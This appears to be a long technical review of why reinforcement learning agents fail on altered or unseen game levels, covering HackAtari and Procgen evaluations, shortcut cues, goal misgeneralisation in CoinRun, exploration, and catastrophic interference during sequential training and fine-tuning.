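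Blüml and colleagues tested six standard agents that learn from pixels: DQN, three later relatives of it (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, an actor-critic method that gathers experience on many machines at once. All had trained for 200 million frames on the original games only. Most were networks that other groups had released, but Blüml and colleagues trained the PPO agents themselves. They tested the agents on 32 variations of 17 games without further training, running 30 episodes for each combination of agent and game.

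Scores in different games use different scales, and an alteration can also change what random play earns. Blüml and colleagues therefore subtract the random score before comparing:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{var}} - R_{\text{var}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|}$$

where $M$ is the agent's score and $R$ the score of random play, on the variation and on the original game. A change of −100% means that the agent has fallen to the level of random play.

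Pong is the clearest example. A Pong score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21, and random play scores −20.6. PPO scored 18 on the original game and −15 against the opponent that stands still. Its margin over random play fell 85%, from 38.6 points to 5.6. DQN's score fell slightly further, from 19 to −15.

The reason is that the original opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Delfosse and colleagues had shown in 2024 that agents learn to use the opponent's paddle in this way. The shortcut is hard to spot by looking inside the agent, and only changing the game exposed it. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that influence a network's decision, mark the ball and both paddles, so the agent appears to be watching everything it should.

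IMPALA's margin fell only from 9 to 6 in the same test. It was a weaker Pong player to begin with, but the result shows that agents do not inevitably rely on the paddle.

### People and agents on the same variations

To check that the variations were easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited members of the public online and kept data from 128 of them. Each person practised one game in its original form for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for another 15 minutes, and then played a variation of it for 15 minutes. The study covered 15 games, with one variation each.

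People improved on 13 of the 15 variations, on 11 of them by a large amount. IMPALA was the sturdiest of the pixel-based agents, yet it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, and the other agents did worse. The scores for six of the variations show how varied the failures were:

| Variation | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
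| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. When the cars were stopped, making the crossing trivial, people doubled their score but PPO lost three quarters of its score. In Boxing, a change of colour reduced an almost perfect agent to the level of random play. In Space Invaders, moving the protective shields three pixels to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475, although PPO lost only about a fifth of its margin over random play.

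The failure in Kangaroo is different, and looks more like pursuing the wrong goal than misperceiving the game. The player is a mother kangaroo who climbs to her joey and can punch monkeys for points on the way. Blüml and colleagues report that agents prioritized fighting enemies over reaching the joey. In a version without monkeys, the agents lost their main source of points and scored nothing.

People's scores fell in only two of the altered games, Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist. When the Ms. Pac-Man maze changed, people lost about 37% of their margin over random play, while PPO lost 98%. Blüml and colleagues suggest that people were tired, since most players' scores had already slipped between practice and the first scored round, or that they habitually followed safe paths that did not exist in the new maze. The second explanation would mean that people overfit too. The Bank Heist variation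 adds police cars that constantly chase the player, but it also gives a higher reward for each robbery. People's scores fell from 269 to 242, and every standard agent tested on this variation scored 0.

IMPALA's average score across all 17 games is an exception, since it stayed above that of professional game testers on the variations. Large scores in some games kept the average high even though IMPALA's performance fell in most. In Asterix, its score rose from 3,543 to 240,218 when the character changed to Obelix, but random play also scored about nine times as much in that variation. The count of 10 losses out of 15 also depends on the correction for random play. It appears to include Bowling, where IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62 but random play gained more. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's distributed data collection and smoother updates may explain its robustness, but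 they did not test this.

The comparison with people has weaknesses. People always played the variation last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. They could also keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variation, whereas the agents' weights were frozen. Many participants were poor players with plenty of room to improve. They lost heavily at Pong, and in Boxing they averaged slightly below random play on both versions. The study therefore shows that the agents were much better than these people at most of the original games, but that their skill depended on details that people could ignore. This is a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests.

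### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

If agents fail because they depend on the wrong details of an image, replacing the image with a description of its objects might help. Blüml and colleagues tested several PPO-trained agents that receive such descriptions. Some receive a simplified picture that marks where the objects are, and others receive a list of objects with their positions and other properties.

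Object-based agents coped well with new colours. One that sees only black-and-white masks of the objects scored 259 on ordinary Breakout and 256 with a red paddle and ball, while pixel-based PPO fell from 391 to 4. The object-based agents coped less well with changes to gameplay. The mask-based agent's score fell from 19 to 12 against the motionless Pong opponent, and every object-based agent scored 0 in Kangaroo without enemies, including the mask-based one, which had scored 8,425 on the original. The most robust agents were SCoBots, which use decision trees over readable properties of objects and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 variations. Some of the object-based agents had trained for only 40 million frames, so comparisons with the pixel-based agents are not exact.

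How an agent receives an object's position also matters. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, point out that object-based agents usually get screen coordinates. In Asterix, the player has to collect cauldrons that appear at different heights. A cauldron five pixels to the right of the player requires the same move anywhere on the screen, but in screen coordinates each location is a new input, so the agent has to relearn the response for each one. Derstroff and colleagues subtracted the player's position and velocity from those of every object, so all these situations produce the same numbers.

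Agents trained on 13 Atari games for 40 million frames were tested on HackAtari variations of 10 of those games. When object positions were given as screen coordinates, an agent built on a transformer (a network that can process a set of objects in any order) lost 30% of its score, and one built on a simpler network lost 62%. When positions were given relative to a reference object, the losses were 4% and 7%. The method needs a sensible reference object. In a game of tag, the agent made 22.4 catches per episode when positions were relative to the player, but only 0.7 when they were relative to an irrelevant moving object. All the Atari agents also got exact object positions from the game's memory, which a robot with a camera would not have.

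In the same tests, pixel-based PPO lost only 7% on the HackAtari variations, which seems at odds with the earlier study. Derstroff and colleagues used a different selection of variations, and they measured losses from the lowest possible score instead of the score of random play. When they shifted the whole picture slightly within the screen, pixel-based PPO lost 88%. An agent can therefore look robust or fragile depending on which alterations the tester chooses. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that HackAtari has no common scale of difficulty, which makes the size of a drop hard to interpret. They also warn that developers may eventually tune agents to its variations.

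### Measuring Procgen scores against random play

Random play also matters for interpreting Procgen's gaps. Keshari, whose Heist agents did no better than chance on new levels, applied the same check to the easier version of eight Procgen games. For each game, he trained six PPO agents on 200 levels for 8 million steps, using two network designs, and tested them on 100 unseen levels. He then measured the random floor, which is the score of a policy that picks all actions with equal probability, on the same levels.

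This exercise also exposed an ambiguity in what "the agent's score" means. A PPO network outputs a probability for each of the 15 actions. During training, the agent samples from these probabilities, so an action with a probability of 30% gets chosen about 30% of the time. At test time, the experimenter can continue to sample or can always take the most probable action. The two rules give nearly the same behaviour if one action usually dominates, but they can differ greatly if the probabilities are spread out. These are the average scores on unseen levels:

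| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |

In Miner, the same networks scored five times the random floor when they sampled their actions and about half of it when they always took the most probable one. Sampling scored higher in all six runs, probably because it keeps the agent from getting stuck, as the agent without memory does in the guessing game described earlier when it repeats a wrong label until the episode ends. Suppose a Miner agent is stuck behind an obstacle and gives "left" a probability of 30%, more than any other action. If it always takes the most probable action, it will push left indefinitely, because the picture doesn't change. If it samples, it will soon try something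 else and get free.

Keshari also considered whether the cause was that many of the 15 actions do the same thing. In Miner, three actions move left. If each has a probability of 15%, the agent chooses "up" at 20%, even though the total probability of moving left is 45%. He added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing, but the Miner score did not improve (it was 0.47). This is evidence against the second explanation, but it does not prove the first.

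In FruitBot, however, taking the most probable action gave a higher score than sampling in all six runs, so there is no general way to convert one kind of score into the other.

In five of the eight games, sampled scores on unseen levels were clearly above the floor. The results for BigFish and BossFight were inconclusive with six runs, and Heist's score was indistinguishable from the floor. Completing a Heist level earns 10 points and failing earns none, so the scores convert directly to success rates. The sampled policy completed about 29% of unseen levels, random play completed 32%, and always taking the most probable action completed 5%.

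In the longer runs of 25 million steps, Heist agents that took their most probable action averaged 3.55 on training levels and 0.92 on unseen ones. The first score is about the same as random play on the training levels (3.54) and the second is well below the floor, so the gap of 2.6 is again misleading as a sign of moderate overfitting. When FruitBot agents sampled their actions, their score on training levels rose from 24.1 after 8 million steps to 26.9 after 25 million, while their score on unseen levels fell from 22.9 to 21.0. The longer runs also used 16 times as many parallel copies of the game, so the extra steps may not be the only cause.

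Researchers sometimes judge whether training has finished by a policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over actions. Keshari found this unreliable too. The policy's entropy on Miner was 77% of the maximum, but about two thirds of that came from spreading probability over actions with the same effect, so the policy was less undecided than its entropy suggested.

### How other studies score their agents

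Keshari then read the evaluation code released by 12 earlier Procgen projects, including Procgen itself. Eleven of them test on unseen levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their PPO-type agents. Nine of these do not explicitly choose sampling in their test code, but either inherit a default setting or reuse the sampling step from training. Six of the eleven also report a running average of recent test episodes, collected while training continues, so the figure combines results from several versions of the policy instead of measuring a single finished agent.

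The audit shows that most of the projects left an influential choice unstated, but it does not show that any published result is wrong. In the six projects with running averages, the training and test scores come from matching procedures, so they can at least be compared like for like. The choice of test levels can also matter. Across three random draws of Heist levels, the p-value for the difference between the two network designs' scores on unseen levels ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold depended on the draw.

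Keshari's agents were weak, so his results are limited evidence about well-trained ones. He trained them for eight million steps, about a third of the standard training length for the easier games, and left out the usual rescaling of rewards. They averaged 0.19 on unseen levels, on a Procgen scale where 0 is roughly the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen and 1 is close to the maximum. Agents with stronger preferences between actions would probably depend less on the action rule. The study also had only six runs per game, so it could have missed moderate effects. Short training is less likely to explain the Heist result, because it persisted at 25 million steps and the original Procgen agents also ended near a score of 2 on unseen Heist levels.

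Random play is an easy baseline to beat. In Dodgeball, the agents scored 1.09 and random play scored 0.47, a statistically clear difference, but an agent trained without seeing the screen scores about 1.5. Beating random play therefore shows that an agent has learned something, though it may only be a useful habit that doesn't depend on what is on the screen.

### Locating a failure and explaining it

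Held-out tests can show that an agent fails and by how much, provided the experimenter reports a random agent's score and how the tested agent selects actions. They reveal much less about the cause. In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) criticize the current practice of running agents on unseen tasks and counting successes, because the count is reliable only with many tasks and does not identify the decisions that led to a failure.

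Their alternative scores every step. They use families of similar tasks, such as driving a car around an obstacle to a goal, with the start and the goal moved one unit to the left in each new task. From successful demonstrations on a few tasks, they train a network to assign a number to each position. The number must fall with every step towards the goal, stay at or above zero in safe positions, and be negative in a collision. They then run an agent on unseen tasks and count the steps that break these rules. Agents with fewer violations also solved more of the unseen tasks. A violation shows where an agent stopped making progress, which a success rate does not, but it doesn't explain why the agent went wrong there. The method also needs demonstrations and a family of closely related tasks with deterministic dynamics.

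PPO's score fell from 7,225 to 357 in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze. The agent may have memorised routes, its network may misread the unfamiliar walls, or it may have relied on a cue that the new maze lacks, and any of these would produce a low score. The Pong variation is more informative because it alters only the opponent's movement, the suspected cue. But it also creates images that never occurred in training, with the opponent motionless while the ball approaches, and their unfamiliarity could cause part of the drop. Separating these causes requires controlling what the agent sees during training as well as at test time.

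## Experiments that isolate why agents overfit

To find out why an agent fails on new levels, an experimenter can change one thing about its training, keep the rest fixed, and see whether the failure shrinks. Researchers have tested four possible causes this way: irrelevant cues on the screen, networks that serve two purposes at once, narrow exploration, and goals that coincide during training. Some of these experiments isolate the cause they test much better than others.

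### Cues that track progress

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, began with an agent trained on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where reward comes from moving forward. Importance maps highlighted the score and timer. The training levels play out in much the same way each time, so the timer tracks the character's progress fairly well. The maps also highlighted clouds, which scroll backwards as the character runs forwards.

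These maps show only that the network responds to the scoreboard, so Song and colleagues changed what the agent could see. An agent that saw only the scoreboard reached their training target of 5,000 points. They then trained agents on the normal picture with the scoreboard blacked out. Average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with the older of two network designs and from 1,130 to 1,250 with the newer one, with a standard deviation between runs of about 40. The scoreboard therefore caused some of the overfitting, but a gain of about 10% suggests it was not the main cause.

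Sonic's levels also differ in layout. To remove that complication, Song and colleagues built tasks in which the physics, reward and goal never change and only the observation does:

$$o = h(f(s),\, g_\theta(s))$$

Here $s$ is the true state, $f$ is a view of it that is the same in every level, $g_\theta$ is a view that depends on the level number $\theta$, and $h$ combines the two. An agent can use either view to solve a training level, but only $f$ is useful in a new level.

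In the simplest version, the policy multiplies the observation by a matrix. Many matrices solve a single training level equally well, including ones that produce a policy that gets 30% of its information from $f$ and 70% from $g_\theta$. The generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific dimensions. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent always leaves a gap, because it never removes the part of the policy that relies on $g_\theta$.

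Extra layers and extra width often reduced the gap here, although a larger network might be expected to overfit more. In another test, the agents saw only $g_\theta$, so they could do well only by memorising. The older network from the CoinRun experiments memorised 30 levels but not 50. The newer one memorised 2 levels but not 5, and an enlarged version of it could not memorise even 2. In CoinRun, the enlarged network generalises best and the older one worst. How readily a network memorises therefore depends on its design as well as its size.

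These synthetic tasks isolate the cause they test better than any other experiment in this area, because nothing else varies. But they are artificial. The irrelevant half of the observation is always in the same place, so penalizing the weights applied to it would easily solve the problem. The same penalty would not work as easily for clouds that drift across a screen.

### One network for the policy and the value

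Actor-critic agents that learn from images usually have one network with two outputs, a policy and a value estimate. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this design pushes the agent towards irrelevant cues. In their example, two levels of the Procgen game Ninja open with the same arrangement of platform and bombs but have different backgrounds. The correct first move in both is to go right. A PPO agent finishes the first level in 24 steps and the second in 50. With a reward of 10 at the end and a discount factor of 0.999, the value of the opening state is 9.76 in the first level and 9.51 in the second.

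The two openings differ only in their backgrounds, so a network has to recognise the level from the background to predict both values accurately. The policy uses the same internal features, so its actions can come to depend on the background too.

Training two separate networks is the obvious remedy, but earlier work by Cobbe and colleagues had found that it made agents much worse even on their training levels. The policy's own learning signal is sparse and noisy, and the value prediction helps the network to learn useful features. Raileanu and Fergus therefore gave the policy network something else to predict, the advantage:

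$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

DAAC trains the policy network to predict the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. The advantage should depend less than the value does on how many steps remain. A separate network learns the value, so the value loss never updates the policy network.

They also tested two partial versions of DAAC on four games. One kept the separate value network but had the policy network predict the value instead of the advantage. The other used a single network to predict both. DAAC did better than either on unseen levels, so neither a more accurate value estimate nor the extra prediction task explains the whole benefit. But DAAC also did better on the training levels, which could account for some of its improvement on unseen ones.

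A comparison with PPG, a method that trains the policy network partly on values, helps with this problem. With PPO's average Procgen score set to 100 for both training and unseen levels, PPG scored 144.5 on training levels and 152.2 on unseen ones, while DAAC scored 131.0 and 162.3. DAAC generalised better despite a lower training score. The full method, IDAAC, also penalises features that reveal which of two observations came first in an episode. This raised the score on unseen levels by only 1.4 points, to 163.7, which is well within the variation between runs.

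Raileanu and Fergus offer a second, much weaker line of evidence. They trained six PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that the agents with less accurate value estimates did better on new levels. But training on more levels makes values harder to memorise and also improves generalisation, so value error and generalisation would rise together even if neither affected the other.

### States the agent never visited

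An agent may also do badly in a state because it has no experience of anything like it. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this without a neural network. Their agents kept a table with a separate entry for every action in every square of a 5-by-5 grid. They trained from one corner, four steps from a goal, and were tested from another corner, eight steps from the same goal. Reaching the goal earned 2 points, and each step that didn't reach it lost 0.04 points.

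Two agents learned from the same update rule but explored differently. One took a random action some fixed fraction of the time. The other chose the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ is how often it has tried action $a$ in state $s$, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus for rarely tried actions. Both quickly learned the best route from the training corner. From the new corner, the agent with the bonus reliably found the best route, while the other did far worse and varied widely between runs. Its best setting was to act at random 90% of the time, which still did not close the difference.

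A table has no visual cues to misread and no shared features, so neither explanation above can account for this result. Something besides exploration also mattered. Two methods that learn from whole episodes, with only simple exploration, performed better than one of the two agents and worse than the other. Jiang and colleagues suggest that information about a reward spreads to rarely visited states sooner when an agent updates its value estimates along the whole route at once.

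EDE, a method built for Procgen, extends a relative of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns instead of an average. It trains five copies of the network's output layers and explores actions on which their predictions disagree, since disagreement suggests a lack of data. Returns also vary because the agent cannot identify which level it is in. More data would not reduce that variation, so EDE has to separate it from the uncertainty caused by a lack of data. EDE's median score on unseen levels was almost three times that of the method it extends.

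Jiang and colleagues count a higher test return from the same amount of interaction as better generalisation. This is a sensible measure, but it can improve without the gap between training and test returns shrinking. In BigFish, EDE averaged 27.5 on training levels and 22.1 on unseen ones, while PPO averaged 9.2 and 3.7. EDE scored much higher, but both agents lost about 5.5 points on unseen levels. The grid experiment is therefore better evidence than the Procgen scores that narrow exploration causes overfitting in particular.

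### Skill that survives while the goal changes

An agent tends to play badly in states it has never experienced or misreads. By contrast, the CoinRun agent that ran past the moved coin still played skilfully but headed for the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a capability failure, where the agent dies, gets stuck or wanders.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of a test run $\tau$. One is that the agent was pursuing some goal, and the other is that it was following a fixed rule with no goal:

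$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first sum runs over possible reward functions $R$ and the second over possible rules $d$, with $\eta$ giving the prior probability of each. Goal misgeneralisation means that the return is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for a policy that walked to where the goal used to be, and 7% for one that had memorised a route and got lost from a new starting point. Nobody can compute these sums for a game like CoinRun, so researchers diagnose goal misgeneralisation there by watching what the agent does.

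Langosco and colleagues varied how often the coin appeared in a random place during training. Random coins in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure. The algorithm and the network had not changed, so the training levels were responsible. However, an imperfect cue can still mislead an agent. When they placed cheese somewhere within a region near the upper right corner of a maze, agents kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large.

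Another game shows that an agent can learn to treat a means to reward as the goal itself. Keys open chests, and the agent earns reward only by opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth seeking out. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although it needed only half the keys.

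It is also hard to say exactly which goal an agent has learned, because its policy and critic can learn different ones. In CoinRun, the critic's value estimate was highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and whether or not there was a coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Its policy had learned to move right rather than to stay where the critic's estimate was highest.

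Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help. When the agent's internal state was used to decide when to ask, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further tests suggest that this internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, what looks like a wrong goal, preferring the wall to the coin, may be partly a failure to perceive the coin.

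### How earlier training shapes the goal

When two cues predict reward equally well, the network's built-in tendencies and its training history determine which one the agent follows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more in its mazes, but the result depended on the object. An agent trained on a red cross mostly followed the shape, while one trained on a red diamond mostly followed the colour.

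Brown and Young trained 108 PPO agents to reach an object in a maze. Some agents had the same object throughout training, and others had one object followed by another. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, for 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the rest, excluding near-ties.

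Preferences learned in the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, training on the first also limited what the agent learned from the second. After training on a red diamond, an agent retrained on a red cross developed a stronger preference for red but only a weak preference for crosses.

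Their mathematical model suggests a reason. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises those values until the goal reaches a fixed total. Suppose that the total is 4 and that all features learn equally fast:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 1 | 2 |

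After the red diamond, a red cross is already worth 2 because it is red. The 2 points still needed are split equally between red and the cross shape. With no shared feature, the order makes no difference in this example, and the experiments showed no strong effect of order in that case either.

The full model allows features to be learned at different speeds and to affect one another. With 57 fitted parameters, it predicted the choices of 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects. Brown and Young measured its error by KL divergence, which grows as the predicted probabilities move further from the observed ones. The error was 0.151 for the full model, 0.153 for a version that used both stages but left out their order, 0.204 for a version that used only the last stage, and 0.368 for predicting that all choices were equally likely. What an agent trained on clearly matters,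 but order had only a small effect overall. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the individual cases.

### Predicting generalisation from the weights

A network that has learned to rely on the wrong features may have traces of this in its weights. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin and Elbers (2025) trained a large set of PPO agents, measured each agent's average return on hundreds of unseen levels, and then trained a second network to predict that return from the agent's weights alone. One version of the predictor received the raw weights, arranged like an image, and another received summary statistics for each layer, such as the variance and the largest value.

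In simple mazes, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.94 with raw weights and 0.89 with summary statistics. In CoinRun, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.57, respectively. The better CoinRun predictor accounts for about a third of the variation in scores between agents.

The weights therefore contain some information about how well an agent will do in new levels, but that information may not be about overfitting. Moulin and Elbers predicted the test return rather than the generalisation gap, so an agent that had learned more would get a higher prediction. Their CoinRun agents trained for only 150,000 steps, compared with 256 million in the original study, and many may have differed mainly in how much they had learned. Song and colleagues found that a simpler measure, the overall size of a policy's weights, predicted generalisation poorly because it generally kept growing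 even as training levelled off.

Moulin and Elbers then froze the predictor and added its output to PPO's training objective, so that updates favoured weights with a high predicted score. Across 30 agents per method, the modified PPO averaged higher returns on unseen levels in both games. Although this is an intervention, they compared it only with ordinary PPO, so some other restraint on the weights might have worked equally well.

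### Whether the causes add up

These causes overlap. The Ninja background is an irrelevant cue of the kind Song and colleagues studied, and value prediction is one reason a network learns to use it. Exploration can help an agent separate some cues that occur together. In BigFish, where the player must avoid larger fish, "move up" and "avoid the big fish" may lead to the same action at the start of a level. Jiang and colleagues point out that an agent that meets big fish from every direction can learn the difference. But exploration could not have helped the original CoinRun agent, because the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level.

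Different games also respond to different remedies. Jiang and colleagues list these average scores, on training levels and then on unseen ones:

| Game | PPO | IDAAC | EDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 → 3.7 | 21.8 → 18.5 | 27.5 → 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 → 1.6 | 4.9 → 3.2 | 15.9 → 13.3 |
| Plunder | 6.1 → 5.2 | 24.6 → 23.3 | 8.2 → 4.9 |
| Heist | 7.1 → 2.5 | 4.5 → 3.5 | 7.2 → 1.5 |
| Miner | 11.7 → 8.4 | 11.5 → 9.5 | 1.1 → 0.7 |

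EDE did far better than IDAAC in Dodgeball and far worse in Plunder. In Miner, EDE barely learned to play, so the small gap between its scores on training and new levels doesn't show that it generalizes well. In Heist, it learned the training levels as well as PPO did but scored lower on new ones, so better exploration does not always prevent overfitting. The comparison slightly favours IDAAC because its developers tuned it for each game, whereas EDE's developers tuned it only on BigFish.

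Jiang and colleagues tested changes aimed at two of the suspected causes, separately and together. Predicting a distribution of returns lets a network represent similar states as having different values in different levels, which reduces the pressure to recognise the level. This change alone improved DQN's scores on unseen levels, and adding an exploration bonus improved them further. Adding the bonus to ordinary DQN lowered its scores. Without the distribution, the agent could not distinguish a state it had rarely visited from one whose value differed between levels, so it explored in the wrong places. The benefit of fixing one cause can therefore depend on whether another has been fixed first.

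## Training on one task after another: how earlier behaviour is lost

Brown and Young's agents still favoured blue objects after retraining on a red cross, but skills are often less durable. An agent that masters one task and then trains on another can lose the first skill almost completely, even if its network has enough capacity for both.

### How an update on one state changes another

A value function with two weights can show the mechanism. It describes each state by two features, multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results. State A has features (1, 0.5), state B has features (0.5, 1), and the weights are (0.8, 0.4). The estimated value of A is 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.0, which is correct. The estimated value of B is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, but the correct value is 0.

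The agent now trains only on B, using gradient descent on half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.1. Each update changes the weights in proportion to B's features. The first update moves the weights to (0.76, 0.32), which lowers B's value from 0.80 to 0.70 but also lowers A's from 1.00 to 0.92. By the time B's value reaches 0, the weights are (0.48, −0.24) and A's value has dropped to 0.36.

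The weights (1.33, −0.67) would give both states their correct values, so the loss comes from the order of the data rather than a lack of capacity. The agent would have reached those weights if it had alternated between updates on A and B. Training on B alone stops at the first weights that fit B, because no error remains to correct. Returning to A helps, but slowly if the agent trains on each state in long blocks. The estimate for A is 0.59 after the second block on B and 0.74 after the third.

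Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measure the effect by the inner product of two gradients:

$$\rho_{A,B} = \nabla_\theta J_A^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta J_B$$

where $J_A$ and $J_B$ are the losses on A and B, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. A small update on B with learning rate $\alpha$ changes the loss on A by about $-\alpha\rho_{A,B}$. If $\rho_{A,B}$ is positive, learning about B also reduces the error on A, and if it is negative, the error on A grows. After the first update in the example, A is 0.08 too low and B is 0.70 too high. Their features have an inner product of 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, so $\rho_{A,B}$ is −0.08 × 0.70 × 1 = −0.056.

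If states A and B shared no features, training on B would not change the agent's estimate for A, but it also could not improve that estimate, even if the estimates for both states were too high. Interference is the same effect that lets a network generalise from one state to another. It does harm when the two estimates need to change in opposite directions.

### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, the agent's choices determine what data it collects, so an inaccurate estimate can keep it from collecting the data that would correct the error. Suppose the agent chooses between state A and another state worth 0.5. Once interference has lowered its estimate of A's value from 1.0 to 0.36, the agent prefers the other state and visits A only when it explores at random.

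Temporal-difference learning also spreads the error to other states. A state one step before A, with no reward on the way and a discount factor of 0.99, has a correct value of 0.99. But the agent computes the target for that state from its current estimate of A, so the next update moves the state's value towards 0.36. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that off-policy temporal-difference learning may fail to converge to the optimal values even with a linear value function.

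Low interference can also accompany poor generalisation. Bengio and colleagues compared image classifiers with agents that uncover an image piece by piece before naming it. Less interference went with a smaller generalisation gap in the classifiers but a larger one in agents that learned by temporal differences from enough images, which suggests that these agents were memorising states separately. On Atari games, a Q-learning update reduced the error on neighbouring frames far less than ordinary regression towards a trained network's values did. The gradients of neighbouring frames became more alike when the targets depended more on actual rewards and less on the agent's own estimates.

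### Forgetting within a single game

Researchers usually treat an Atari game as one task, but its later stages can look quite different from its opening. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) tested whether learning about one part of a game damages play in another. In their "Memento experiment", they trained an agent until its score stopped rising, then started every episode of a second agent from the point the first had reached. The second agent had a separate network, so neither network's updates could affect the other.

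In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of linked rooms with few rewards, one agent stopped improving at about 6,600 points. A second agent went on to a maximum of 14,500, whether it started with the first agent's weights or random ones. A lack of exploration does not fully explain the first agent's plateau, because its replay buffer already held experience from beyond that point.

Across the Atari suite, the second agent improved on the first in 75% of games, with a median improvement of 25%. These agents used Rainbow, which adds several refinements to DQN. The same experiment with plain DQN gave a median improvement of 17%. Training one Rainbow agent for twice as long raised the median by only 3.3%, and doing so with a network twice the size raised it by 7.4%.

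Besides having separate weights, the second agent began every episode at the frontier, so it got far more practice there than an agent that had to play its way to the same point. Avoiding interference therefore cannot explain all of the score gains.

In a second, more direct test, Fedus and colleagues divided each game into segments by score, trained the network on one segment and measured its prediction errors on the others. They froze the copy of the network that supplies the targets, so moving targets could not explain the changes in error. In Pong, training on one segment generally reduced errors in all of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased errors in the other four. Breakout also showed strong interference, and training on later segments harmed earlier ones more than the reverse. Some games therefore act like a single task and others like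 several. Fedus and colleagues connect the harmful cases to sample inefficiency, since an agent has to keep relearning what it loses.

### Losing a skill before it is needed

Developers often start from a network that already has useful skills and fine-tune it on a new task. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, show how the agent can lose those skills before it can use them. They divide the new task's states into "close" states, which the agent meets from the start, and "far" states, which it can reach only after learning to handle the close ones. While the agent trains on the close states, interference changes its behaviour in the far ones.

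Researchers pre-trained an agent on *Montezuma's Revenge* from Room 7 onwards, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from the first room. Its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably during the first 20 million steps, when it seldom reached that room. The rate rose again once the agent returned to the room, but never regained its earlier level.

The second example was a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push another object around a wall, all in one episode. The pre-trained policy could already do the last two stages. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, its success rate on the final stage had fallen to zero, although the policy still gave high probability to some of the correct actions. Fine-tuning was no better than starting with random weights. When the agent eventually relearned the last two stages, it used a different policy. Forgetting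 also occurred in larger networks.

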